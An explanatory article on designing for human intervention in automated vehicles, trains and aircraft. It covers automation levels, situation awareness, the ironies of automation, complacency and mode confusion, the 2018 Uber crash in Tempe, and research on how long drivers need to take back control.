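# Designing for human intervention in automated cars, trains and aircraft

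## What does it mean for a person to intervene in an automated vehicle, train or aircraft?

Human intervention in automated transport means a person advises, corrects, stops or takes over a car, train or aircraft that a machine is driving or flying. For example, a Boeing 747-SP flying from Taipei to San Francisco lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit, sounded an alert and disengaged. The aircraft fell into a steep spiralling dive, and the pilots understood what was happening and recovered only seconds before it would have hit the sea.

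Barry Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), recounts this accident, which he helped to investigate for the US National Transportation Safety Board. The investigators thought the captain would probably have avoided the dive if he had switched off the autopilot and flown by hand as soon as the engine lost thrust, as all pilots train to do. The crew therefore had an early chance to step in and a late one. Each was an intervention point, which is a moment and a means by which a person can act on an automated system. The operator is the person who has to use an intervention point, whether a driver, pilot, train driver, attendant, controller or someone who helps from a distance.

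### Forms of intervention

Much of the work of intervening is monitoring the automation and correcting it. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car in front, may notice in a curve that the gap is wrong and brake. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of much of the vocabulary of automated driving, uses "supervise" to cover both watching and responding. On a semi-automated train, the driver in the cab watches for obstacles and people on the track. Airline pilots check that the autopilot and the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust to hold a chosen speed, are doing what the pilots selected.

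A takeover is the transfer of control from the automation to a person, and a takeover request is the signal that a person must resume control. The term for this signal is "request to intervene" in SAE International's standard and "transition demand" in UN vehicle rules. In one of the SAE standard's examples, a car that needs no supervision loses a radar sensor. It alerts the driver and keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down, so that the driver can take over in an orderly way. The 747's crew had no such interval, because the alert and the loss of control came at the same time. A train driver may have to take over where a highly automated stretch of line meets a less automated one.

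A person sometimes has to take over without a request from the automation. In some automated cars, for example, the driver must react to a burst tyre, which they can feel through the wheel or seat. A silent failure, which the automation does not detect or announce, may give no such cue.

Stopping the system is simpler, at least on the ground. A car driver can brake. Some cars park themselves only while a person standing outside holds down a button on the key fob, so that person can stop the car by letting go if a dog runs in front of it. On a line where trains run without staff on board, controllers can stop other trains from approaching a derailment. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so pilots who switch off the automation must fly the aircraft themselves.

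In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises a vehicle by giving it information or a new instruction, while the vehicle continues to drive itself. For example, if a car stops at unannounced roadworks, the assistant can draw a path around them. If it stops for a large object, the assistant may recognise the object on camera as an empty bag. The closest equivalent on railways is giving a stopped train permission to continue. Under the Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), the British regulator's guidance for trains without staff, a train that has stopped for an obstacle should continue only after an authorised person has recorded the suspected cause and confirmed that it is safe to go on. Air traffic controllers advise too, but they talk to pilots, who then program the aircraft. Near Cali, in Colombia, a captain took "cleared to Cali"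 to mean "cleared direct to Cali" and reprogrammed the flight management system to match. The system dropped the waypoints in between, the crew could not work out where those waypoints had gone, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

In remote driving, a person at a distance directly controls the vehicle's steering, braking or acceleration. In an example from SAE International, a delivery vehicle breaks down on a campus road and a remote driver returns it to its yard. An airliner's pilots, however, sit on board, and on unattended railways the control centre ordinarily authorises movement while the system drives the train.

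### Levels for cars, grades for trains

Road and rail each have a numbered scale that sorts automation by what remains for people to do.

| Level or grade | Name | What remains for a person |
|---|---|---|
| SAE 0 | No driving automation | All the driving |
| SAE 1 | Driver assistance | Either steering or speed control, plus supervision |
| SAE 2 | Partial automation | Watching the road, supervising, taking over at once when necessary |
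| SAE 3 | Conditional automation | No supervision, but a response to takeover requests and evident faults |
| SAE 4 | High automation | Nothing while the system is engaged; driving outside its design conditions |
| SAE 5 | Full automation | Nothing while the system is engaged |
| GoA 0 | On-sight operation | Driving by sight, including keeping clear of other trains |
| GoA 1 | Non-automated | Driving, on a route and at a separation that the system secures |
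| GoA 2 | Semi-automated | Responsibility for acceleration and braking (equipment may do the work), the track ahead, doors and emergencies |
| GoA 3 | Driverless | Overseeing the train, emergencies, sometimes doors |
| GoA 4 | Unattended | Nothing on board; control-centre staff may handle emergencies |

The grades began in urban rail, where IEC (2025), the latest edition of an international standard for urban train control, still uses grades 1 to 4. Rail JU, the European Union's rail research body, uses the same grades for main-line trains. London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, before the grades existed, roughly matches grade 3. Glasgow has rebuilt its subway, aiming to run trains unattended.

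The same number means different things on the train and car scales. A GoA 3 attendant looks after a train that drives itself, whereas the driver of a Level 3 car may have to drive it within seconds. For car drivers, the most important change is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver must monitor, while a Level 3 driver need only be receptive, which SAE International compares to being able to respond to a fire alarm without having monitored it. From Level 4 upwards, the car must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state, without help. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

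Both scales assign duties, but neither indicates whether people can carry them out. SAE International states that a driver who neglects to watch the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

Aviation has no single scale of this kind in general use, probably because engineers automated the cockpit one function at a time and pilots engage those functions in different combinations. One number for the whole aircraft would hide most of the differences in which functions are automated and who has final authority. The autopilot on the Jetstream 41, a turboprop airliner, could fly a precise vertical and lateral path while the pilots set the speed by hand. On the Boeing 777, an autothrottle can hold the speed as well, but only in some modes. Manufacturers also differ over final authority. In *A Human Factors Perspective on Automated Driving* (Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues,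 2017), which collects the views of twelve researchers, Neville Stanton points out that Boeing pilots can override the automation's protective limits, while Airbus pilots in the normal control mode cannot.

### Situation awareness

A person who intervenes needs to know what is going on, which researchers call situation awareness. The standard definition, associated with the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and predicting what they will do next.

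A driver on a motorway is coming up on a van in the neighbouring lane. She sees the van, its flashing indicator and a slow lorry ahead of it (perception). She understands that the van's driver wants to overtake the lorry (comprehension). She predicts that in two or three seconds the van will be in front of her, moving more slowly than she is (projection), so she eases off. A driver who has just looked up from a phone may see the vehicles and the indicator almost at once but still be far from predicting what the van will do.

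In their review, *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation*, Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues (2020) write that people who have lost awareness must recover it before they can intervene effectively, and that there may not be time to do so. An operator who has lost awareness is out of the loop, whether because of boredom, misplaced trust or a display that hides what the automation is doing. Of the 74 studies in the review, 41 concerned roads, 21 aviation, nine shipping and only three railways, so claims about train drivers often rest on research into other operators.

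### Unexpected and unanticipated events

An unexpected event is a known kind of event that happens when the operator is not looking for it, such as a car suddenly cutting in. An unanticipated event is one for which neither the designers nor the training prepared a response. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, pointed out that this difference limits simulator training. Instructors can simulate rare events that are "known to the trainer but not to the trainee", but they cannot simulate a fault that nobody knows about.

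The crash of a Boeing 777 at San Francisco in 2013 comes close to the unanticipated kind, because nobody had prepared crews for losing speed control in that particular way. On the approach the pilots reduced thrust by hand, and the autothrottle responded by entering a mode in which it no longer controlled speed. Strauch reports that Boeing had not told its customers that this could happen. Neither the pilots nor the airline's instructors knew, and the only sign in the cockpit was a small visual cue. The aircraft struck the edge of the runway about 20 knots below the selected speed, and three people died. The example fits only partly, since Boeing had designed the mode and watching the airspeed is basic flying, which is why the investigators also blamed the crew's monitoring.

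Most experiments test unexpected events because an experimenter has to program the event beforehand. The simulator studies that Strauch cites are typical. In one, a vehicle cut in front of the participants, and those in highly automated cars took considerably longer to brake than those driving manually. In another, the vehicle ahead braked hard, and response times increased with the degree of automation. These events surprised the drivers, but they already knew how to respond. Drivers would probably take at least as long to react to an event in which they had to work out what to do.

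### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck, and most discussion of the subject still starts from it. She argues that designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to remove him by automating what they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to supporting them.

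Operators then get no practice at manual control. Physical skills decay without use, especially the fine sense of how far and when to move a control, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent his shifts monitoring may now be inexperienced. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. The monitoring operator also lacks the up-to-date understanding of the plant's state that comes from controlling it. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing.

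An operator takes over when something has gone wrong. Abnormal conditions call for unusual actions, so the operator should be more skilled and less loaded than average, but automation leaves them less skilled and more loaded. They may overcorrect and make the process oscillate, and then be unable to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own handling.

She argues that closer monitoring would not solve the problem. She cites vigilance research to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, as happened on the 747. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need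 a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's findings about skill, memory and attention rather than an experiment of its own, and the steps of its argument do not all apply equally well to every system. A driver who uses automation only on motorways still gets practice in town, but has only seconds to build up a picture of the situation, where a plant operator could take half an hour. Bainbridge allowed for such differences. She wrote that a system should shut itself down where doing so is simple and inexpensive, whereas an aircraft in flight must be stabilised instead. Where a failure develops within seconds and without warning, only a reliable automatic response will do. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Later methods of dividing tasks between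 people and machines address the same problem.

Strauch reexamined the argument 34 years later and concluded that its problems remained unresolved. His strongest evidence is three accidents in which pilots left the speed to the autothrottle and did not notice in time that it was wrong. In 1984 a DC-10 landed in New York about 30 knots too fast and ran off the runway. In 2009 a Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam slowed to 107 knots when its crew had selected 144. The third was the 2013 San Francisco crash. Such repetition is unusual because airlines and regulators read accident reports from all over the world.

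Strauch also found no industry-wide or regulatory standard for how much manual practice operators should get. The airline in the San Francisco crash told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying. Training lags behind the functions designers add, partly because it costs money and brings none in, and the US Federal Aviation Administration observed in 2013 that pilots often taught themselves to use the automation on ordinary flights. Strauch adds an irony of his own, that automation can hide the fact that an operator's skills were weak to begin with. The captain of a Jetstream 41 that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had twice failed flight examinations before passing, and he habitually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. On his last approach, in snow and without outside visual references, the autopilot kept to the path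 while he let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled.

Accidents picked to illustrate an argument cannot show how often takeovers fail, because successful takeovers are seldom reported. Strauch himself says flying had become much safer. When Bainbridge wrote, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. By 2017, the country's most recent fatal commercial jet accident was the one in San Francisco. He attributes the improvement to better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. Automation can evidently improve safety overall despite the ironies, at least where the operators are professionals who are regularly examined.

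Much of what researchers assumed about people and automation came from highly trained operators in closely supervised industries. Car drivers lack that level of training and supervision. Strauch thought new research was especially urgent because the same kind of technology was now reaching people with little training. When he wrote, it was still undecided whether a driving test should cover manual driving, automated driving or both.

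## Why do people lose track of a system that runs itself?

Operators lose situation awareness under automation for at least four reasons. Attention fades when there is almost nothing to detect. Reliable automation gives operators good reason to do something else. People who only watch a process understand it less well than people who control it. And an operator can pay full attention yet be wrong about which mode the system is in. These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, a camera that detects a driver looking at a phone won't help a pilot who looks at the right display but misreads it.

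### Declining vigilance

Vigilance is the capacity to keep watching for a signal that seldom comes. The classic evidence that it declines over time is Norman Mackworth's work from the 1940s. Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving round a blank dial in equal steps and to report the rare times it jumped twice as far. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour. The jumps were easy to see for anyone looking for them, so the misses came from flagging attention rather than poor eyesight or lack of skill. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) cites this work among the studies showing that people supervise poorly.

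Watching a quiet system is also hard work, so an operator can evidently be bored and strained at the same time. *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment* (Willems and Heiney, 2002) describes experiments in which people grew tired from sustained monitoring and rated its workload as high. Airline pilots in another study complained that automated cockpits required constant scanning.

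A motorway offers more to look at than a blank dial does, so the laboratory result may exaggerate the problem for drivers. Vasta and Biondi (2025) point out in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that studies of cars that steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision have disagreed. Some found that drivers glanced away from the road much more often when the automation was on, and others did not. The findings on mental workload also conflict.

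### Complacency

Operators also look away because they have something else to do and the automation seems to be working. Much of this behaviour is a reasonable response to experience, although researchers call it complacency, which suggests a fault of character.

Suppose an automated car needs its driver's help, without warning, once in 5,000 hours, and the driver uses it for an hour a day. On average, she will wait almost 14 years for the first failure. If she glances at the road every ten seconds, she will look about 1.8 million times in those years without seeing anything the car can't handle. If she instead spends a third of her time looking at her phone, each failure has a one-in-three chance of beginning while she does so. On average, it would take about 41 years for that to happen, and until then her own experience would give her no sign that the habit is dangerous.

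Many drivers would also get no practice at taking over, because they would sell the car before it first needed them. The manufacturer, however, would see 20 failures a day if 100,000 such cars were each driven for an hour daily.

Self-driving test cars have varied widely in reliability. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) compares how far manufacturers' cars travelled in California between disengagements, when the car stops driving itself and a person takes over. The 2017 figure was 4.5 miles for Mercedes-Benz and 5,596 miles for Waymo, Google's self-driving company. At an average of 30 mph, a Mercedes-Benz test driver would have had to take over every nine minutes, and a Waymo test driver about every 187 hours, or more than four working weeks.

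American drivers, by comparison, had one crash in about 490,000 miles. The figures aren't directly comparable, because most disengagements would not have led to a crash. Endsley argued that the cars still needed an alert person. But the best of them were already reliable enough to make watching seem pointless. Lu and colleagues cite other researchers who similarly argue that intermediate automation may be particularly hazardous, because it drives the car but requires a person to monitor it.

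Lu and colleagues classify driving by what people actually do, because a car's specified level of automation doesn't determine how closely its driver watches the road. If two drivers are in identical cars that control both steering and speed, but one watches the road continuously and the other looks up now and then, the cars are in different driving states, even though both drivers have the same duty.

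### Watching instead of acting

Someone who controls a process has to compare its present state with the desired one, choose an action and predict the effect. The result then shows whether the prediction was right. Someone who only watches can skip these steps and will not discover a misunderstanding until it matters. Similarly, memory research has found that people remember material they produced themselves better than material they only read.

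Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the idea in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. Some participants made the decisions themselves, some left them to the program, and others shared them with it to varying degrees. When the program failed and participants had to decide unaided, those with low situation awareness took longer. Participants who had worked with less automation kept better awareness and, according to Willems and Heiney's summary, were more able to do the task by hand. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness most likely fell under greater automation because participants had shifted from active to passive processing of information.

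Leaving even one decision to the operator may help. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* describes a 2014 experiment in which a computer located and identified targets during a flight task. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when they kept final control over releasing the weapon than when the system was fully automated.

It also matters which part of the work the person keeps. Endsley and David Kaber found in 1999 that people recovered better from a failure if the automation had required them to help carry out the actions. They took longer to recover if they had been able to queue up targets well in advance, probably because their attention was on later steps when the failure occurred. But awareness was better at some of the higher levels of automation, which is evidence against the claim that more automation always reduces awareness.

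### Mode confusion

A mode is a setting that changes how the automation responds to the same command. In an Airbus A320, pilots use one knob to select either a rate or an angle of descent, depending on the mode. Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an A320 near Strasbourg as a possible mode error, in which the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they intended an angle of 3.3 degrees. At 140 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees means losing about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended about four times as fast as the crew intended.

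Willems and Heiney write that users must know which mode is active and which procedures belong to each mode. Each added mode gives the operator more to learn and check. When the automation does something unexpected, the operator may also try to correct a problem that doesn't exist. The crew of the Boeing 777 at San Francisco had the opposite difficulty, because they kept relying on the autothrottle after it had stopped controlling the speed.

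A similar mistake in a car can leave nobody steering, if lane keeping has switched itself off and the driver believes it is still on. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen but do not count it as a driving state, because neither the person nor the machine is doing the task.

### What happens when the automation fails

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments to test whether more automation makes failures harder to handle. Lu and colleagues cite this meta-analysis as statistical support for the "lumberjack hypothesis", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

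The experiments covered many different tasks, so Onnasch and colleagues first ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation. They divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it takes over later stages or leaves the person less to do within a stage. In air traffic control, a tool that predicts a conflict between two aircraft has a lower degree of automation than one that also chooses which aircraft should turn.

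They then compared this ranking with the ranking of the results using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the result rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and 0 if there is no consistent direction. The table gives the averages across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
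| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse performance after a failure. The evidence on awareness and workload was weaker. Five experiments suggested that awareness fell as automation increased, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The workload result was borderline statistically significant.

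In Endsley and Kiris's experiment alone, tau was −0.84 for both performance after the failure and situation awareness, and zero for workload. This fits their explanation, because participants lost awareness without any consistent change in how hard they felt they were working.

The most useful finding for designers comes from six experiments that compared systems that analyse information with systems that also choose an action. With the more automated systems, routine performance tended to improve (tau = +0.68), but performance after a failure tended to worsen (tau = −0.90). The second figure needs caution because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern. They rejected the simpler advice that a medium amount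 of automation is best, because each increase seemed to have some drawback.

Rank correlations also show only the direction of an effect. An engineer can't tell from a tau of −0.34 whether operators of a more automated system will need one extra second or twenty, or how many more will fail altogether.

### Does the trade-off hold in realistic work?

Students took part in most of the 18 experiments, and only three used experts. A student who has just learned a laboratory task differs a good deal from a licensed control-room operator. Jamieson and Skraaning went further and argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just in degree. They see complex systems as essentially unpredictable, so they think designers can't use experiments on simple tasks to deduce how people will perform in complex ones. They argued that researchers should instead study complex work directly and draw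 design principles from what they find.

Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the trade-off in a realistic process-control simulation and did not find it. Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and others replied that the simulation was not a proper test. For example, it did not measure routine performance, so it could not show one kind of performance improving as the other declined. They also suggested it might have been too small to detect the effect.

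The disagreement was part of a wider one about whether levels of automation are useful to designers. Kaber, who had helped develop one of the scales, was concerned that individual experiments gave inconsistent results. Wickens (2017) replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying some parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others could address some of Kaber's concerns. Endsley also defended the levels but thought designers needed a model that covered more than the amount of automation.

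Willems and Heiney's own experiment shows that studies of realistic work can produce mixed results. Sixteen certified air traffic controllers handled simulated traffic on operational equipment, with varying amounts of automated help in detecting conflicts between aircraft. More automation generally lowered situation awareness, but on some measures limited automation was worse than full automation. More automation also raised workload, contrary to the trend in the meta-analysis. Where expert observers saw a difference in the controllers' performance, they rated it better with more automation. The controllers were new to the tool, which may explain the extra workload, and the experiment didn't test how they would cope if it failed.

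The trade-off is therefore best established for people with limited experience who do a fairly simple task and then lose the automation completely. Many car drivers are more like these people than like licensed control-room operators. The meta-analysis gives reason to expect that professionals in complex systems will have trouble after a failure, but only a realistic test of the particular system can show how much.

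### Endsley's model of human oversight

Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) combines decades of such research into a model of how people oversee automation. The model centres on what she calls the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust it is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. "Robust" here means able to handle a wide range of conditions.

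In her model, this happens in two main ways. First, operators come to trust reliable and robust automation and give it less attention, especially when other tasks compete for it. Second, the division of work affects how engaged they are. An operator who only supervises takes in information passively and may lose awareness even while looking at the right displays. The model therefore links complacency to the passive watching that Endsley and Kiris studied.

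Interface design can counteract both effects. Endsley recommends displays that make the automation's current mode and limits easy to see, show what it is about to do and help people through changes of mode. The aim is "informed trust", in which operators judge whether the automation is working, has good data and can handle the present situation. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) still treats the conundrum as a significant obstacle to effective oversight.

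Despite the conundrum, better automation can make a system safer overall, even if the operator becomes much worse at intervening. Suppose a system fails once every 100 hours and its operator catches nine failures in ten, so one failure goes uncaught every 1,000 hours. Engineers then improve the system so that it fails once every 1,000 hours, but the operator, who is now less attentive, catches only five failures in ten. One failure now goes uncaught every 2,000 hours, which is half the previous rate.

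A safety engineer who still assumes that the operator will catch nine failures in ten, as before, would expect only one uncaught failure in 10,000 hours, when the real rate would be five times higher. These numbers are invented, but the same mistake can occur in any safety calculation that treats the operator's alertness as independent of the automation's reliability.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and the road and to take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

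| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 45 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Also classifies her as an unknown object and a bicyclist; does not slow down for her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent; does not begin emergency braking | Looking down |
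| About 1 | Still driving | Looks up at the road |
| 0.02 | Still driving | Begins to steer left |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Steering |

The vehicle slowed from 45 to 39 mph only because it was approaching a planned right turn. The sensors had detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, so the problem lay in how the software interpreted the data. Each time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier path, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. It therefore could not determine that she was walking into the vehicle's lane. When it classified her as an unknown object, it treated her as stationary. Uber's design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, as WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*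 reports.

This was a silent failure. The broadcaster KQED quotes the safety board's preliminary finding that the system was operating normally, with no faults or diagnostic messages. Uber had not designed it to alert the operator when emergency braking was needed, so she could learn of the danger only by looking at the road.

The operator's phone was streaming a television programme. She had placed it at the bottom of the centre console at the start of the trip, and she looked down for long periods throughout. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *NTSB discusses findings on self-driving Uber crash that killed a Tempe woman*, she was on the phone for 34 per cent of the 31 minutes the vehicle was moving, or about ten and a half minutes. This suggests complacency more than a gradual decline in vigilance, because the system had been driving for only about 19 minutes and her attention was divided from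 the beginning.

There was little on the route to watch for. The vehicle was on its second lap of an established test loop. Crash records for that stretch of road showed no pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years. The city later counted 66 pedestrians there in 24 hours, and a nearby concert had probably raised that number.

Her job also gave her a legitimate reason to look away from the road. According to a Voice Media Group news report, operators had to monitor diagnostic messages on a screen in the centre of the dashboard and tag events for later review. Uber had earlier assigned two people to each vehicle. The NTSB found that the screen had made monitoring simpler, but that having only one operator increased the demands on that person. Removing the second person also left nobody in the vehicle to notice that she was watching her phone.

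Uber had removed or weakened other safeguards as well:

- It had deactivated Volvo's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving. IEEE Spectrum gives the reason as possible interference between Volvo's radars and Uber's sensors.
- Its own system would not brake hard merely to reduce the force of a crash that it could no longer avoid. Engineers wanted to prevent unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, so the design relied on the operator at that point.
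- It had cameras that recorded what operators were doing, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

The vehicle was roughly 70 feet from Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact. An operator who had not been watching would have had to look up, understand what she was seeing and brake in that time, so she was almost useless as a backup in the final second. She could have helped only by watching continuously during the preceding minutes, when nothing appeared to require it.

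The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. The operator had been distracted by her phone throughout the trip, and the NTSB gave her resulting failure to monitor as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Visual Expert's *Death By Uber Part 2* quotes a caveat from the NTSB's accident report that drivers rarely look outside their lane in a curve, so even an attentive driver might not have seen Herzberg as early as the sensors detected her. But a driver who saw her a second or two later could still have braked.

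A single crash can't prove that automation caused the distraction, because people also look at phones while driving ordinary cars. But the NTSB called prolonged visual distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and faulted Uber for not recognising that risk. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and allowed Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to work alongside its own system. Only the emergency braking could slow the vehicle before a person responded.

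## How long does a driver need to take back control?

A driver who receives an urgent takeover request usually steers or brakes within about three seconds. But she may need ten seconds or more to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing, and her steering may take more than 30 seconds to settle. Researchers have timed takeovers to each of these points, which is one reason the times they report range from under a second to about 40 seconds.

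### The stages of a takeover

Suppose a car with conditional automation is travelling along a motorway while its driver reads messages on her phone. The car detects that roadworks have closed the lane ahead and sounds a takeover request. The driver then has to:

1. notice the request
2. look up at the road
3. put the phone down and get her hands on the wheel and her feet on the pedals
4. understand the scene, including where the other vehicles are, how fast they are moving and what the car can't handle
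5. choose what to do, such as braking or moving to the next lane
6. steer or brake
7. steady the car in its new lane or at its new speed.

The stages of taking back control overlap. For example, a driver may grab the wheel while still looking around. Researchers also don't all put the stages in the same order. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) places the return of the hands and feet after the choice of a response. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues) begins with the eyes moving from the other task to the road and then scanning the scene.

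Moving the hands and feet back to the controls takes time. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment of their own in which drivers took longer to move their arms from the other task to the controls than to perceive and process the request, especially when their arms had far to go. This movement seems to take about as long whatever is happening on the road. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed from one takeover situation to another. But understanding the situation takes longer when there is more to understand, so a driver can have her eyes on the road and her hands on the wheel before she knows whether there is a car beside her.

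Most experiments measure the time from the takeover request to the driver's first steering or braking, and this interval is usually called "takeover time". Researchers commonly count a response once the driver has turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. Takeover time therefore shows when the driver acted, but not whether she had understood the scene first.

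### The first steering or braking input

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, who had their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals until they took over. Many studies compared several conditions, so the pool contained 520 average takeover times. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Only five studies used a real car, and times on the road may differ from those in simulators.

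Takeover time depends on the situation, so 2.72 seconds is not a fixed property of drivers. In one of the fastest experiments, participants took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign. In the slowest, the car counted down from 60 seconds, so drivers had no reason to hurry, and they took almost 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish between how quickly people can take over and how quickly they are motivated to. Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they touch the controls.

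Across the studies that compared a short time budget with a long one, the long budget added 1.35 seconds to the mean takeover time. An earlier review of 25 studies also found that mean times rose, from 1.14 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.04 seconds with a 7-second budget. The designer of a car with a 10-second budget therefore can't assume that drivers will still respond in 2.7 seconds.

The published means are also somewhat too low because they leave out any participant who hit the obstacle without reacting. These participants had no takeover time to record.

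In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers took to resume control without time pressure. A simulated car prompted 26 drivers to take over with no hazard ahead, as might happen before leaving a motorway. The drivers had been either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*. Drivers who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more.

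The driver who took 25.7 seconds might have acted much sooner in an emergency. But most planned handovers are not emergencies, and a car that allows only five or ten seconds for a response will sometimes interrupt a driver who is taking over at a comfortable pace. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers advise designers to consider the range of times, not just the average.

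### Understanding the traffic

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how well people understood the traffic around them, separately from any movement of the hands or feet. They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, seen from the driver's seat. The clips lasted 1 to 20 seconds. After each one, participants placed cars on an overhead view of the road to show where the traffic had been when the clip ended, and indicated each car's speed relative to their own.

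Participants placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off at about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. This matters most for a driver who has to change lanes. She can move in front of a car 50 metres behind in the next lane if it is travelling at her speed, but if it is going 10 metres per second (36 km/h) faster, it will be alongside in five seconds. A driver who has been looking for eight seconds may know that the car is there without knowing how fast it is catching up.

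A driver can sometimes act safely in less than these times. One who only has to brake for a queue needs to know what is in front of her and perhaps what is close behind, and can ignore much of the rest. On the other hand, a real driver might take longer than the participants to understand the same scene, because they were watching from the first frame and had no phone to put down and no car to control.

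*Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving* describes a numerical model that predicts a driver's awareness from the time since the transition. The paper also suggests that a car could monitor awareness as it develops by counting how many times per second the driver's gaze settles on something. This would be a better guide than just detecting that the driver's eyes point forwards, although the model's data came from people watching clips, not driving.

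### Steadying the car

A driver who has started to steer may still steer badly. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) reports results for 37 drivers in the first minute after automation switched off on a simulated motorway. All had used the simulator and its automation before. In one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes of use. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds or more. Each time, drivers steered and controlled their speed for about a minute before the automation resumed.

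For the first ten seconds, drivers made few steering corrections and the car wandered little within its lane. Both measures then rose sharply and settled only after about 35 to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues interpreted the first ten seconds as a delay before drivers properly resumed control. But drivers may have made few corrections partly because the automation had just been holding the car in the middle of its lane, leaving little to correct.

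Drivers coped better with the regular switch-offs, which they could expect. When the automation switched off because they had looked away, they took 15 to 20 seconds to return their attention to the road ahead, and their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. They also made fewer steering corrections. Their cars wandered more for about the first 35 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant.

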